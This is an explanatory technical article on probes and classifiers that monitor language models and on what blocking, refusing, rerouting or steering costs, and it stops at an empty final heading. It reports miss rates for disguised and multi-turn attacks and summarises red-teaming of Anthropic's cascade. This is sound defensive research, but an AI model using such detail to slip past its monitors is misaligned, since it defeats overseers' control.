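# Acting on a language model's internal state: blocking, rerouting, rewriting and steering, and what each costs

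## What a detector sees inside a model and where one can act

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Each prediction takes billions of calculations, and almost none of the intermediate results appear in the answer. For about ten years, researchers have trained small classifiers on these results to find out what a model is processing, and commercial services now use such classifiers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that their work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks informed the detectors Google runs in user-facing versions of Gemini, its language model.

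A detector only produces a number, so somebody has to decide what the system does when the number is high. The system can refuse, stop halfway, pass the request to a weaker model, try again, or change the model's internal calculation. These responses are all interventions, and they differ widely in how much they worsen the service for harmless users. Much of the difference comes from where in the model's processing the system acts.

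### One request through the model

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier tokens and adds its result to the numbers in each list. The list for one token at one layer is an activation, and all the activations together make up the model's internal state. *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual length of a list at 3,000 to 8,000 numbers for models with seven to eight billion parameters.

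After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The serving software picks one of these tokens, appends it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. This repeats until the model produces a marker that ends its turn.

The model processes the prompt in one pass, or a few if the prompt is long, and then generates the answer one token at a time. Each activation depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so a detector reading the activations at the last prompt token has access to the full request but none of the reply.

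### The probe and what it costs

The simplest detector is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in an activation h by a weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

score = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here d is the number of values in the activation. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a sum of 3 gives 0.95 and a sum of −3 gives 0.05. Developers find w and b without changing the model. They run labelled texts through it, save the activations, and adjust w and b until the scores fit the labels as closely as possible.

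When a probe scores every token, a single odd word can make the score jump. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), who built a defence for Anthropic's Claude models in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore average the score over neighbouring tokens. Averaging over a whole prompt hides a short harmful passage in a long document, so one of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tried keeps only the highest-scoring tokens. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, instead use a small recurrent network, with about 350,000 parameters, that carries a summary of the earlier conversation from one token to the next.

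These detectors need little extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the amount for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, assuming it has 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each. A probe on every layer needs one multiplication and one addition per number, so 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier built on a four-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probe uses about a million times less computation than the language models they compared it with. A small probe can still detect well. In preliminary tests in *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), a linear probe with 5,377 parameters beat several language models used as monitors,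 two of which had an estimated eight billion parameters.

A probe adds very little arithmetic, but it can still slow a running service. Alfano and colleagues built theirs into the software that serves Beam, a model from their company Reflection AI, on four graphics processors. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe cut output by 4.8% when it shared a processor with the model, and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on its own processor reduced the loss of output to 0.6%, but the operator then pays for five processors instead of four.

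*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) argues that a probe does not literally find things that the text conceals. A fixed model computes its activations from the text in front of it, so anyone who has all of that text, including the hidden instructions, the tool results and the model's own earlier tokens, has all the information in the activations. Gao writes this as I(Y; A | O) = 0, meaning that once the visible text O is known, the activations A carry no further information about the outcome Y. The probe's advantage is that the model has already interpreted the text, so a very small classifier can detect the result.

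In practice that advantage can be large. When Rozenfeld and colleagues diluted harmful conversations with innocent chatter, GPT-4, reading the text, caught only 12% of the conversations in which a model reinforced a user's delusions. Their activation detector stayed above 85% in every category. They conclude that activation monitoring is necessary to reveal what a model is doing. Gao's argument supports a weaker conclusion, since GPT-4 had the same words to work from and a better text monitor might have caught more. Results with newer text monitors are mixed. Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in long agent sessions, against 72.7% for the language model Kimi K3, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. On isolated requests, the text monitors did better whenever false alarms had to be rare.

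### Counting the errors

The operator sets a threshold, and the intervention happens when the detector's score exceeds it. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Detector fires | Detector stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

The 999 alarms on harmless requests are false positives, and the 10 missed harmful requests are false negatives. The false positive rate is 999 out of 99,900, or 1%. The flag rate, the share of all requests on which the detector fires, is 1.1%. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 90 out of 1,089, or 8.3%.

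Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful requests but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so about eleven in twelve alarms will be false. This happens even when the detector works as intended, because harmless requests are about a thousand times as common as harmful ones. A higher threshold would prevent some of the false alarms, but the detector would then miss more than the 10 harmful requests it misses now. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

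Whether 8.3% is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a false positive rate of 1%, and the best language model they tried caught 55%. They concluded that probes and most of the alternatives could not be used alone where a false alarm directly affects the user, but that probes could serve as a first filter. (Detectors have improved since. On a different task, cyber misuse by agents, Alfano and colleagues' probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions while flagging 0.98% of harmless ones.) Such a filter is the first stage of a cascade, in which a detector that takes little compute passes suspicious cases to one that takes more before the system acts. Cunningham and colleagues ran a cascade on a month of real traffic in shadow mode, scoring requests without acting on them. The probe passed on about 5.5% of the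 traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. These flag rates differ about a hundredfold within one system, and neither shows its precision, the share of alarms that were correct.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on whether one counts checks or tasks. An agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps, may be checked many times per task. Gao calculates that a 5% false positive rate per check becomes 40% per task after ten independent checks, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. A detector that ranks cases well may still fail to raise useful alarms. On AgentDojo, a test in which planted instructions try to hijack an agent, one of Gao's probes scored an unsafe attempt higher than a safe one about 92% of the time. But at a threshold fixed in advance to allow 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

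### Where a system can step in

The earliest useful point to act is the last token of the prompt. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a software library that runs probes inside the programs that serve models, and demonstrates it with a toxicity probe on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. An insult scored 0.991 at the end of the prompt, and generation stopped after one of the 20 allowed tokens, a blank line. Acting this early saves the computation needed to generate the answer and leaves no half-finished text on the screen. But the system must judge the request alone, without knowing whether the model would have refused it anyway. Kramár and colleagues study only this case. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on their model, most detections came before the answer began.

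A second place to act is inside the calculation, between one layer and the next. Changing activations there to change the output is called steering. Typically the system adds a steering vector, a list of numbers that is the same length as the activation and represents a direction such as "more inclined to refuse". The later layers then compute from the altered values. Reading activations and changing them are also separate functions in the software. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) adds both to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, which offers neither in its standard form. Khatri's library can read activations and abort a request but cannot yet steer.

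A system can check every token as the model generates its answer. Khatri distinguishes inline probes, which run as part of generation and can stop it, from asynchronous ones, which run alongside and only observe. Even an inline probe may stop the answer slightly late, because vLLM schedules a whole step for many users' requests together before it checks for cancellations. At least one more token appears after the one that set off the alarm, and a few more under heavy load. Making the model wait for a slow probe is worse, because it delays every request in the batch. Alfano and colleagues instead let the model keep running, while the user's software releases each token only once its score has arrived. An operator also has to decide in advance what happens if the probe hangs. Letting the answer continue risks an unchecked harmful reply, while aborting it means refusing a request because of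 a technical fault.

The system can also wait for the complete answer, score it, and then block or rewrite it. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) contrasts this common practice with robotics, where a safety controller intercepts a dangerous movement before the robot makes it. If a chatbot's answer is still in a buffer, waiting to check it mostly just delays the reply, but an agent may already have done something harmful, such as deleting files.

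Some harm shows up only across many messages. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) proposes, but does not test, a series of escalating responses when a conversation's accumulated risk passes a threshold: first a warning and a question about the user's purpose, then extra confirmations or identity checks, then a more conservative model, and finally the end of the session. After incidents with a new model built for long tasks, OpenAI paused its internal use and rebuilt the safeguards to monitor whole sequences of actions, since each step may look permissible even when the sequence leads to harm.

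A system can also grade its responses to a single event. *MAS-Guard* (2026) uses four grades: allow the event, give the agent feedback so that it can correct itself, pause for the user's approval, or block. If several detectors return different verdicts, the system applies the strictest. This rule is predictable, but adding a detector can only make the system more restrictive.

| Action | Where it acts | What the user notices | Can it be undone? |
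|---|---|---|---|
| Log the alarm or send it to a costlier detector | Any point | Nothing, or a short delay | Yes |
| Ask the user to confirm | Before an agent's action | A pause and a question | Yes, at the price of some time |
| Refuse | Before the first token | A refusal in place of an answer | Yes, if the user can rephrase or appeal |
| Break off the answer | At any token | Text that stops short or vanishes | Partly: the user may already have read it |
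| Fallback: a different, usually weaker model answers | Usually before generation | A weaker answer, with or without a notice | For the next request, yes; for decisions based on the weaker answer, no |
| Rewrite the context and generate again | After a draft or an agent's step | A delay | Yes, as long as no draft has gone out and no tool has run |
| Steer | Between layers | Often nothing explicit; the answer changes | The vector can go at once, but text written under it stays in the conversation |
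| End the session or suspend the account | Conversation or account | Loss of access | After a review, with the work interrupted meanwhile |

### Rules with two halves

Rozenfeld and colleagues designed GAVEL to separate detecting from acting. They took the idea from network security, where defenders share rules that pair a suspicious pattern with a response. GAVEL's patterns are combinations of 23 "cognitive elements", small nameable things that a model may be doing at a given token, such as making a threat, building trust or discussing taxes. To collect training data for an element, they give the model about 300 short texts that express it, tell the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and record the activations. A small recurrent network trained on these recordings estimates how likely each element is at every new token.

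The operator then joins elements with AND, OR and NOT. Under the rule against phishing, the model refuses if it is creating content and is directing someone to click on something, grant access or hand over personal information. The operator can change the action, here refusing, without changing the condition, or the reverse. GAVEL allows three kinds of action: stopping the model, overriding its output with a scripted reply, or steering the activations.

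Rozenfeld and colleagues tested only the condition in GAVEL's rules, not the actions. They acknowledge this and argue that the actions are well established and will work with GAVEL's rules as they stand. Even when they compare GAVEL with CAST, a method for conditional steering (steering that applies only when a detector triggers it), they run only CAST's detection step. Alfano and colleagues take a similar shortcut. They replay recorded attacks, count every flagged one as blocked, and estimate that their probe lowers the attack success rate (the share of attempts to get forbidden output that succeed) from 8.27% to 0.56%.

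An action may not suit every condition that could trigger it. GAVEL raised almost no false alarms on harmless conversations that GPT-4.1 wrote on topics close to the nine kinds of misuse in the test. On two collections of ordinary conversations, it fired on 8.8% and 0.8%. A rate of 8.8% is tolerable if the operator only logs alarms, but if every alarm triggers a refusal, about one harmless conversation in eleven is refused.

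In most of its experiments, GAVEL checks the entire conversation, and none of the published rules contains a NOT, so once a condition is met, it stays met. This does no harm if the action is to stop the model, but if the action is steering, the system would keep altering every later reply, including innocent ones, unless the operator shortened the window. Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on labelled passages instead of whole conversations partly so that the score would fall again when the model refuses a harmful request, letting the refusal through.

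## Setting the threshold and checking an alarm before acting

The best threshold depends on how much harm a mistaken intervention does and how much a correct one prevents. Doctors weigh the same two things when deciding whether to treat a patient before the diagnosis is certain, and their rule also works for language models.

### When acting is worth the cost

Let p be the probability that a flagged request is really harmful. Let c be the cost of intervening when the request is harmless, and b the harm that intervening averts when it is not. On average, intervening gains p × b and loses (1 − p) × c, so it is worthwhile when

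p × b > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c / (c + b)

The rule comes from Pauker and Kassirer's model of medical treatment, which *The threshold model revisited* describes. They compare the expected outcomes of treating and not treating a patient who may be ill. In their model, b is how much treatment helps a sick patient and c is how much it harms a healthy one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

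Suppose that refusing a harmful request averts 100 units of harm, and refusing a harmless one causes 10. Refusing is then worthwhile when the probability that the request is harmful exceeds 10/110, or 9.1%. A milder action is to ask the user what the request is for. This might avert only 40 units in a harmful case, since some users will lie, but cause only 0.5 in a harmless one. Asking is worthwhile above a probability of 0.5/40.5, or 1.2%, so the system should have a much lower threshold for asking than for refusing.

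An operator who can ask should also set a higher threshold for refusing than one who can only refuse or do nothing. Refusing loses 9.5 units more than asking in a harmless case and averts 60 more in a harmful one, so it is the better choice only when the probability of harm is above 9.5/69.5, or 13.7%. At 11%, refusing gains an average of 2.1 units over doing nothing, but asking gains 4.0.

The break-even probability is very sensitive to b, which nobody can measure well for rare disasters. If a harm is 100,000 times as bad as a mistaken refusal, the break-even probability falls to 0.001%. Harmful requests may be more common than that in ordinary traffic, in which case the rule would favour refusing everything. But b counts only the harm that the intervention prevents. If the reply would lead to disaster one time in 10,000, or if the user could easily find the same information elsewhere, b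 is much smaller. For some actions, such as rewriting the prompt and trying again, researchers can measure both the benefit and the harm by counting the answers that the action repairs and spoils.

### Why most alarms are false

The probe's score can't be used as p in this rule. Developers often train probes on data in which harmful examples are far more common than in real traffic, so a request that scores 0.9 can still be almost certainly harmless. To calculate the probability that a flagged request is harmful, one needs the base rate, which is the share of all requests that are harmful.

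Suppose harmful exchanges are ten times rarer than in the earlier example, at 100 in a million. A detector that fires on 90% of them and on 0.5% of the harmless ones raises 90 correct alarms and about 5,000 false ones, so only 1.8% of the alarms are correct. Before an alarm, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 1 to 9,999. An alarm is 180 times as likely on a harmful exchange as on a harmless one (90% divided by 0.5%), so it raises the odds to 180 to 9,999, still far below even.

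The table compares ways the operator could respond to these 5,090 alarms, using the costs assumed above. The last two rows add a second detector that confirms 90% of the correct alarms. Each check costs 0.1 units in computation and delay.

| Response to an alarm | Harmful exchanges acted on | Harmless exchanges affected | Net benefit in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 90 | 5,000 | −41,000 |
| Ask the user a question | 90 | 5,000 | +1,100 |
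| Check again and refuse if confirmed, where the second detector confirms 2% of false alarms | 81 | 100 | about +6,600 |
| The same, where it confirms 15% of false alarms | 81 | 750 | about +90 |

The same alarm justifies asking the user a question but not refusing the request. A second check can make refusal worthwhile, but only if the second detector rejects nearly all the false alarms. This is hard because the harmless requests that reach it have already set off the first detector. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary prompts but 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. An operator who estimated the benefit of a second check from ordinary prompts would greatly overestimate it.

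The 1.8% precision is an average over all alarms, and an alarm that barely crosses the threshold is less likely to be correct than one with a very high score. The rule has to hold for these borderline alarms too, so if the average precision only just equals c/(c + b), the threshold is too low and the system is intervening in many cases where it should not.

### Every token is another chance for a false alarm

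False alarms build up over an agent's repeated checks, and faster when a detector tests every token, since one answer may contain hundreds. With a false positive rate of α per test and independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies a failure in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. One of the paper's baselines flagged tokens at random, and flagging about one in 10,000 was enough to raise an alarm on 5% of healthy answers. To keep false alarms to 0.05% of 500-token answers, a detector could wrongly flag only one token in a million.

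The random flags also landed on 32% of the failing answers from Apertus, a Swiss open model, because those answers always ran to the limit of 4,096 tokens, which left more chances for a flag to occur. Their AUROC was 0.89. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen failing case above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Random flags can therefore get a high AUROC when failures are longer than normal answers. A high AUROC can mislead even when it isn't a result of answer length. Gao's monitors reached 0.957 on one benchmark and 0.935 on another, but detected only 64.2% and 71.9% of cases at thresholds set to allow 5% false alarms.

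Errors on neighbouring tokens tend to occur together, so the formula overstates how much they accumulate. De Negri and colleagues avoid the formula by setting the threshold on whole answers. They run the detector over healthy answers and choose the lowest threshold at which no more than 5% of them raise any alarm. On new prompts from the same sources, 4.5% to 5.6% of healthy answers raised an alarm. On two sources kept out of training, the rate fell below 1%, but two of the three probes that read the unmodified models also gave far fewer early warnings there. All their probes flagged longer healthy answers more often, so a threshold set on short chats may be too low for long ones.

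Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms, but it also delays the alarm. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) measures this trade-off for made-up statements. It tests a version of CUSUM, a method from industrial quality control that keeps a running total. Suspicious tokens raise the total and other tokens lower it, though never below zero, and the detector raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Among the made-up statements it detected, this detector took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, while a linear detector that scored each token separately took 31 at the same false alarm rate. Combining evidence well can therefore make alarms faster as well as more reliable. The theoretical minimum delay at a 1% false alarm rate is about 1.3 tokens, so detection could still get faster.

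Misses also add up when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of getting past the detector, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is 64%.

### How many harmless samples are enough

An operator who wants few false alarms has to show that they are in fact few, which takes a large sample of harmless exchanges. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, define the false alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any point. They then choose a threshold that satisfies

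(n × r + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where n is the number of safe sequences in the sample, r is the share of them that raised an alarm, and ε is the highest acceptable risk. Even if none raised an alarm, the left side is 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.05% requires at least 1,999 sequences.

This guarantee holds only on average over the samples the operator might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can still produce a bad threshold. To be 95% confident that a particular detector's false-alarm rate is below ε, the operator needs to see zero alarms in a sample large enough that a detector with a rate of ε would have at most a 5% chance of producing none. For a sample of size n, this requires (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n must be about 3/ε. Estimating the rate takes far more data than showing that it is below a limit, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of false alarms observed.

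| False alarm rate | Minimum sample for the average guarantee | Sample without any alarm that shows the rate is lower, with 95% confidence | Sample needed to measure the rate to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 | about 1,800 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | about 9,500 |
| 0.05% | 1,999 | 5,990 | about 192,000 |

One false alarm raises the required number of samples from 5,990 to about 9,500. All these numbers assume that the samples are independent and drawn from the traffic the system will face. A thousand messages from one user, or a set of polite test questions, provide much less information than the same number of independent samples from that traffic.

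In Gao's test of web agents, only 23 independent harmless cases were available for setting the threshold. A detector with a true false alarm rate of 10% would still raise no alarms in 23 such cases 8.9% of the time. Gao's procedure therefore set no threshold, although the detector had raised no false alarms and a careless report could have listed its rate as zero. Most published tests allow far more false alarms than a busy service can. The 5% limit that Alfano and colleagues used would allow 50,000 interruptions in a million exchanges, although ordinary traffic should trigger fewer alarms than their harmless sessions, which were hard to tell from misuse.

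Careful calibration cannot make up for a poor detector. Schirmer and colleagues monitored a small model's solutions to math problems, using either a separate checking model or the probabilities the small model gave its own tokens. When they allowed false alarms on 30% of correct solutions, the checking model detected more than 90% of the wrong ones, while the token probabilities detected only about half.

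### Two thresholds instead of one

*The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how Pauker and Kassirer extended their model to cases where a second test is available. The doctor sends the patient home if the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, treats at once if it is above an upper one, and orders the test if it is in between. Testing is pointless if no result could change the decision.

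If the refusal that breaks even at a 9.1% probability of harm is paired with a second detector that confirms 90% of harmful requests and 2% of harmless ones, the second check is worth running when the probability of harm before the check is between 0.2% and 49%. This assumes that the check adds negligible delay and computation. Below 0.2%, even a confirmed alarm would not justify refusing. Above 49%, the system should refuse even if the second detector does not confirm the alarm. If the second detector confirmed 15% of harmless requests instead, the lower threshold would rise to 1.6%.

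Kramár and colleagues built such a cascade for Gemini, with a probe as the first detector and a language model as the second. To balance the probe's errors, they gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on near misses a weight of 2. (A near miss is a harmless request that looks like an attack, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened.) They then set the threshold to minimise the weighted error.

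These weights still treat a missed attack as much worse than a false alarm, because they apply to error rates and harmless requests far outnumber attacks. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, one percentage point of false alarms affects about 10,000 times as many requests as one percentage point of misses. Weighting the false-alarm rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate therefore treats one missed attack as equal to about 1,000 false alarms.

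The selected probe averages its scores over a moving window of ten tokens and keeps the highest average. In an earlier version, missed attacks had a weight of only 1. The table compares the two settings of this probe design with Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text.

| Test set | Probe, misses weighted 5 | Probe, misses weighted 1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.21% | 0.3% |
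| Ordinary very long prompts | 1.23% | 0.37% | 0.7% |
| Near misses, single request | 6.71% | 2.01% | 14.09% |
| Near misses, conversation | 11.48% | 1.64% | 19.67% |
| **Missed attacks** | | | |
| Short requests | 8.58% | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Requests inside very long prompts | 3.03% | 9.96% | 6.06% |
| Attacks that build up over a conversation | 26.25% | 39.38% | 13.51% |
| Known techniques for evading safeguards | 2.41% | 7.67% | 8.74% |
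| Requests that a language model disguised | 42.46% | 69.61% | 20.65% |

Lowering the weight on misses cut false alarms on ordinary prompts by 70%, but the probe then missed about twice as many short attacks. It handled the long prompts well, although they averaged more than 900,000 tokens and its training data contained only short ones. It missed more than four in ten disguised requests. Some of these figures rest on little data. Judging by the percentages, the test sets for near misses appear to have contained about 149 requests and 61 conversations, and the 1.23% false alarm rate on long prompts is ten out of 812.

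The cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is very low or very high and sends all other cases to Flash. The weighted error was 2.64% for the probe alone and 2.04% for Flash alone. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash (about 3% for the same setting, according to an appendix) gave a lower error than either. The researchers estimate that such a cascade costs about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

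Sending even more cases to Flash made the results worse because Flash then overturned correct decisions by the probe. No second detector can catch an attack that the probe scores very low, because the cascade never passes that attack on. Choosing thresholds partly at random could help a designer hit an exact budget, but Kramár and colleagues warn against it because an attacker could resubmit a request until it got through by chance.

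### Anthropic's cascade

Cunningham and colleagues use the probe more cautiously. It can clear an exchange on its own, but it cannot refuse one. When its score passes a threshold, a second classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text of both the request and the reply. The system then combines the two raw scores, before squeezing them into the range from 0 to 1:

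final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

If the probe gives +2 and the classifier −4, the final score is −0.7, which corresponds to 0.33 on the scale from 0 to 1. A strongly negative classifier score can therefore outweigh a moderately positive probe score. Mixing helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Their scores on recorded attacks agreed less than those of two text classifiers did. In that comparison the researchers chose the weights on the test data itself, which somewhat inflates the mixture's results, but equal weights did almost as well.

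Cunningham and colleagues also had to train the probe to score unfinished answers. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, although a harmful exchange may begin innocently. If two exchanges share the same harmless opening and only one becomes harmful later, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the opening, since the label is "harmful" half the time. To prevent this, they average the raw score over 16 tokens and weight each token's error by e^z, where z is the averaged score at that token. A token at +3 then counts about 400 times as much as one at −3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an entirely harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which suits a system where one alarm can end an answer.

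Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. Windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens did worse. With its threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the probe alone let through about 1.4% of attacks in a set of roughly 7,000 recorded exchanges. The text classifier based on Haiku did only slightly better. But the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is one reason not to let it refuse requests alone.

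Because the probe passes on only about 5.5% of real traffic, the whole system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single text classifier reading everything, and an eighth of that of an earlier cascade with a text classifier at both stages. In the earlier cascade, the first classifier used 77% of the computation and passed on about 10% of exchanges. Replacing it with a probe that needs almost no computation leaves 23%, and passing on 5.5% of exchanges instead of 10% reduces this to about 13%, or one eighth.

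To test the defence, Anthropic paid people to look for ways to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, the testers found one such vulnerability, and no method that worked on all eight questions.

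| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 |
| Cascade with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 |

The cascade with the probe has the lowest rate, but a single discovery is weak evidence for a ranking. If it were as vulnerable as the cascade of text classifiers, testers would find one vulnerability or none in 198,000 attempts about half the time. Even at the oldest system's rate, this would happen about 12% of the time. Anthropic also changed the rewards and half the questions between the early and late campaigns, which makes the rates harder to compare. The results support the claim that the cascade with the probe, which uses much less compute, is roughly as hard to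 break as the systems that use more compute, but they do not establish that it is harder to break. Experts outside the bounty programme found methods that worked on all the questions against the cascade of text classifiers, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort.

### What a refusal rate of 0.05% means

Cunningham and colleagues report the 0.05% as a flag rate, measured in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for a wider audience, calls it the refusal rate on harmless queries and reports an 87% drop from the previous system's 0.38%. The flag rate includes correct alarms, so the system wrongly flags at most 0.05% of traffic. The comparison with 0.38% is less sound because the two numbers measure different things.

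The 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which ran 5,000 random conversations through a model with and without classifiers meant to block chemical weapons content, and measured how much the classifiers increased refusals. An increase of 0.38% is 19 conversations, so chance alone could have moved the result anywhere from about 0.2% to 0.55%. A sample this size could not have established a rate of 0.05%, which would be two or three conversations.

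Cunningham and colleagues later rebuilt this design with separate classifiers for the request and the reply, and it refused only 0.073% of traffic. They trained the new version on different rules, covering biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, and set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Sharma and colleagues had used looser limits, allowing refusals to rise by up to 0.5% on longer WildChat conversations and accepting a refusal rate of up to 5% on single requests. The fall from 0.38% to 0.073% therefore reflects a different system, a stricter threshold, different traffic and a different way of counting.

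| System | Reported rate | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| First prototype, 2025 | about 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| Chemical weapons classifiers, 2025 | 0.38% | Increase in refusals over an unprotected model |
| Rebuilt version of the 2025 design | 0.073% | Share of production traffic refused |
| One classifier reading request and reply | 0.038% | Share of production traffic refused |
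| Cascade of two text classifiers | 0.036% | Share of production traffic refused |
| Cascade with probe | 0.050% | Share of production traffic flagged in shadow mode |

The new system flags about a third less traffic than the rebuilt version, not 87% less. It also flags more than either of the two designs that came between them, so the probe mainly helps by lowering the cost. This comparison is imperfect, because a figure caption in the same paper attributes all four production rates to the first week after deployment instead of a month in shadow mode. A robustness result applies only to the threshold at which it was measured. In more than 3,000 hours of attacks on the prototype, no tester found a method that got it to answer all the forbidden questions, but its 44% refusal rate was too high for any company to run it as a service.

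At a flag rate of 0.05%, a system raises 500 alarms per million exchanges, and whether refusing is worthwhile depends on its precision, the share of those alarms that are correct. If 100 exchanges per million are harmful and the system flags them all, its precision is 20%, and refusing is worthwhile under the earlier assumptions. If only ten are harmful, its precision is 2%, and refusing does more harm than good. An operator can easily estimate precision by having people review a random sample of flagged exchanges, since 400 reviews are enough to measure it to within about five percentage points. Measuring how many harmful exchanges the system misses is much harder, because they are scattered among the 999,500 it did not flag.

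## Blocking an answer or breaking it off

A system can refuse before the model writes anything, in the middle of a sentence, or after the answer is finished. The timing determines how long harmless users wait, how much harmful text gets out, and how much of a good answer is lost to a false alarm. Developers can also train the model to interrupt itself, without a separate detector. A 2024 method for doing this, called circuit breakers, seemed to have almost no side effects at first, but other researchers found more when they tested it on harder prompts.

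### One answer, stopped at different points

Suppose a model takes 0.4 seconds to process a prompt and then writes 50 tokens a second. It answers one request with 600 tokens, which take 12 seconds to write. The first 200 tokens are harmless background, and dangerous instructions begin at token 201. A probe scores every token, but the system averages the scores over recent tokens, so the average crosses the threshold only at token 230.

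The system can refuse before generation by scoring the end of the prompt and sending a fixed message if the score is too high. The user sees this message after 0.4 seconds, but it replaces whatever the model would have written, which might have been a polite refusal with a safe alternative.

A system that holds back the full answer lets the model write all 600 tokens into a buffer, checks the finished text, and then releases or discards it. Users see none of a discarded answer, and the detector can use the whole text. But every user waits 12.4 seconds for the first word. Over a million answers of this length, the extra waiting adds up to about 3,300 hours. If checking finished answers lowered false alarms from 500 per million to 250, each false alarm avoided would add about 13 hours of waiting across all other users. That may be acceptable for reports that a company generates overnight, but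 not for a chat.

A system that cuts the stream shows each token as it is generated and stops when the running score crosses the threshold, which takes 5 seconds in this example. By then the user has received 230 tokens, 30 of them from the dangerous passage. Clearing the screen helps a little, because someone who reads five tokens a second has only reached about token 23. But if the user's own software receives the text, it has already stored all 230 tokens.

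A short buffer removes most of this problem. If the display runs 30 tokens behind the model, the first word appears 0.6 seconds later, and the system cuts off the answer before the user sees any of the dangerous passage.

| | Refuse before generation | Hold back the full answer | Cut the stream | Cut it, with a 30-token buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word of a harmless answer appears after | 0.4 s | 12.4 s | 0.4 s | 1.0 s |
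| System stops the harmful answer after | 0.4 s | 12.4 s | 5.0 s | 5.0 s |
| Tokens the user receives | 0 | 0 | 230, of which 30 are dangerous | 200, none dangerous |
| Tokens the model generates | 0 | 600 | 230 | 230 |
| What a false alarm at the same point destroys | The whole answer, at once | The whole answer, after a 12-second wait | The last 370 tokens | The last 400 tokens |

Breaking off an answer and losing 370 of its 600 tokens is not always better than blocking it and losing all 600. Half an essay is still useful, but a program that stops midway may not run, and medical advice that breaks off before the warnings could hurt someone. A user who gets an immediate refusal can rephrase the request without having wasted any time.

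### How much text to hold back

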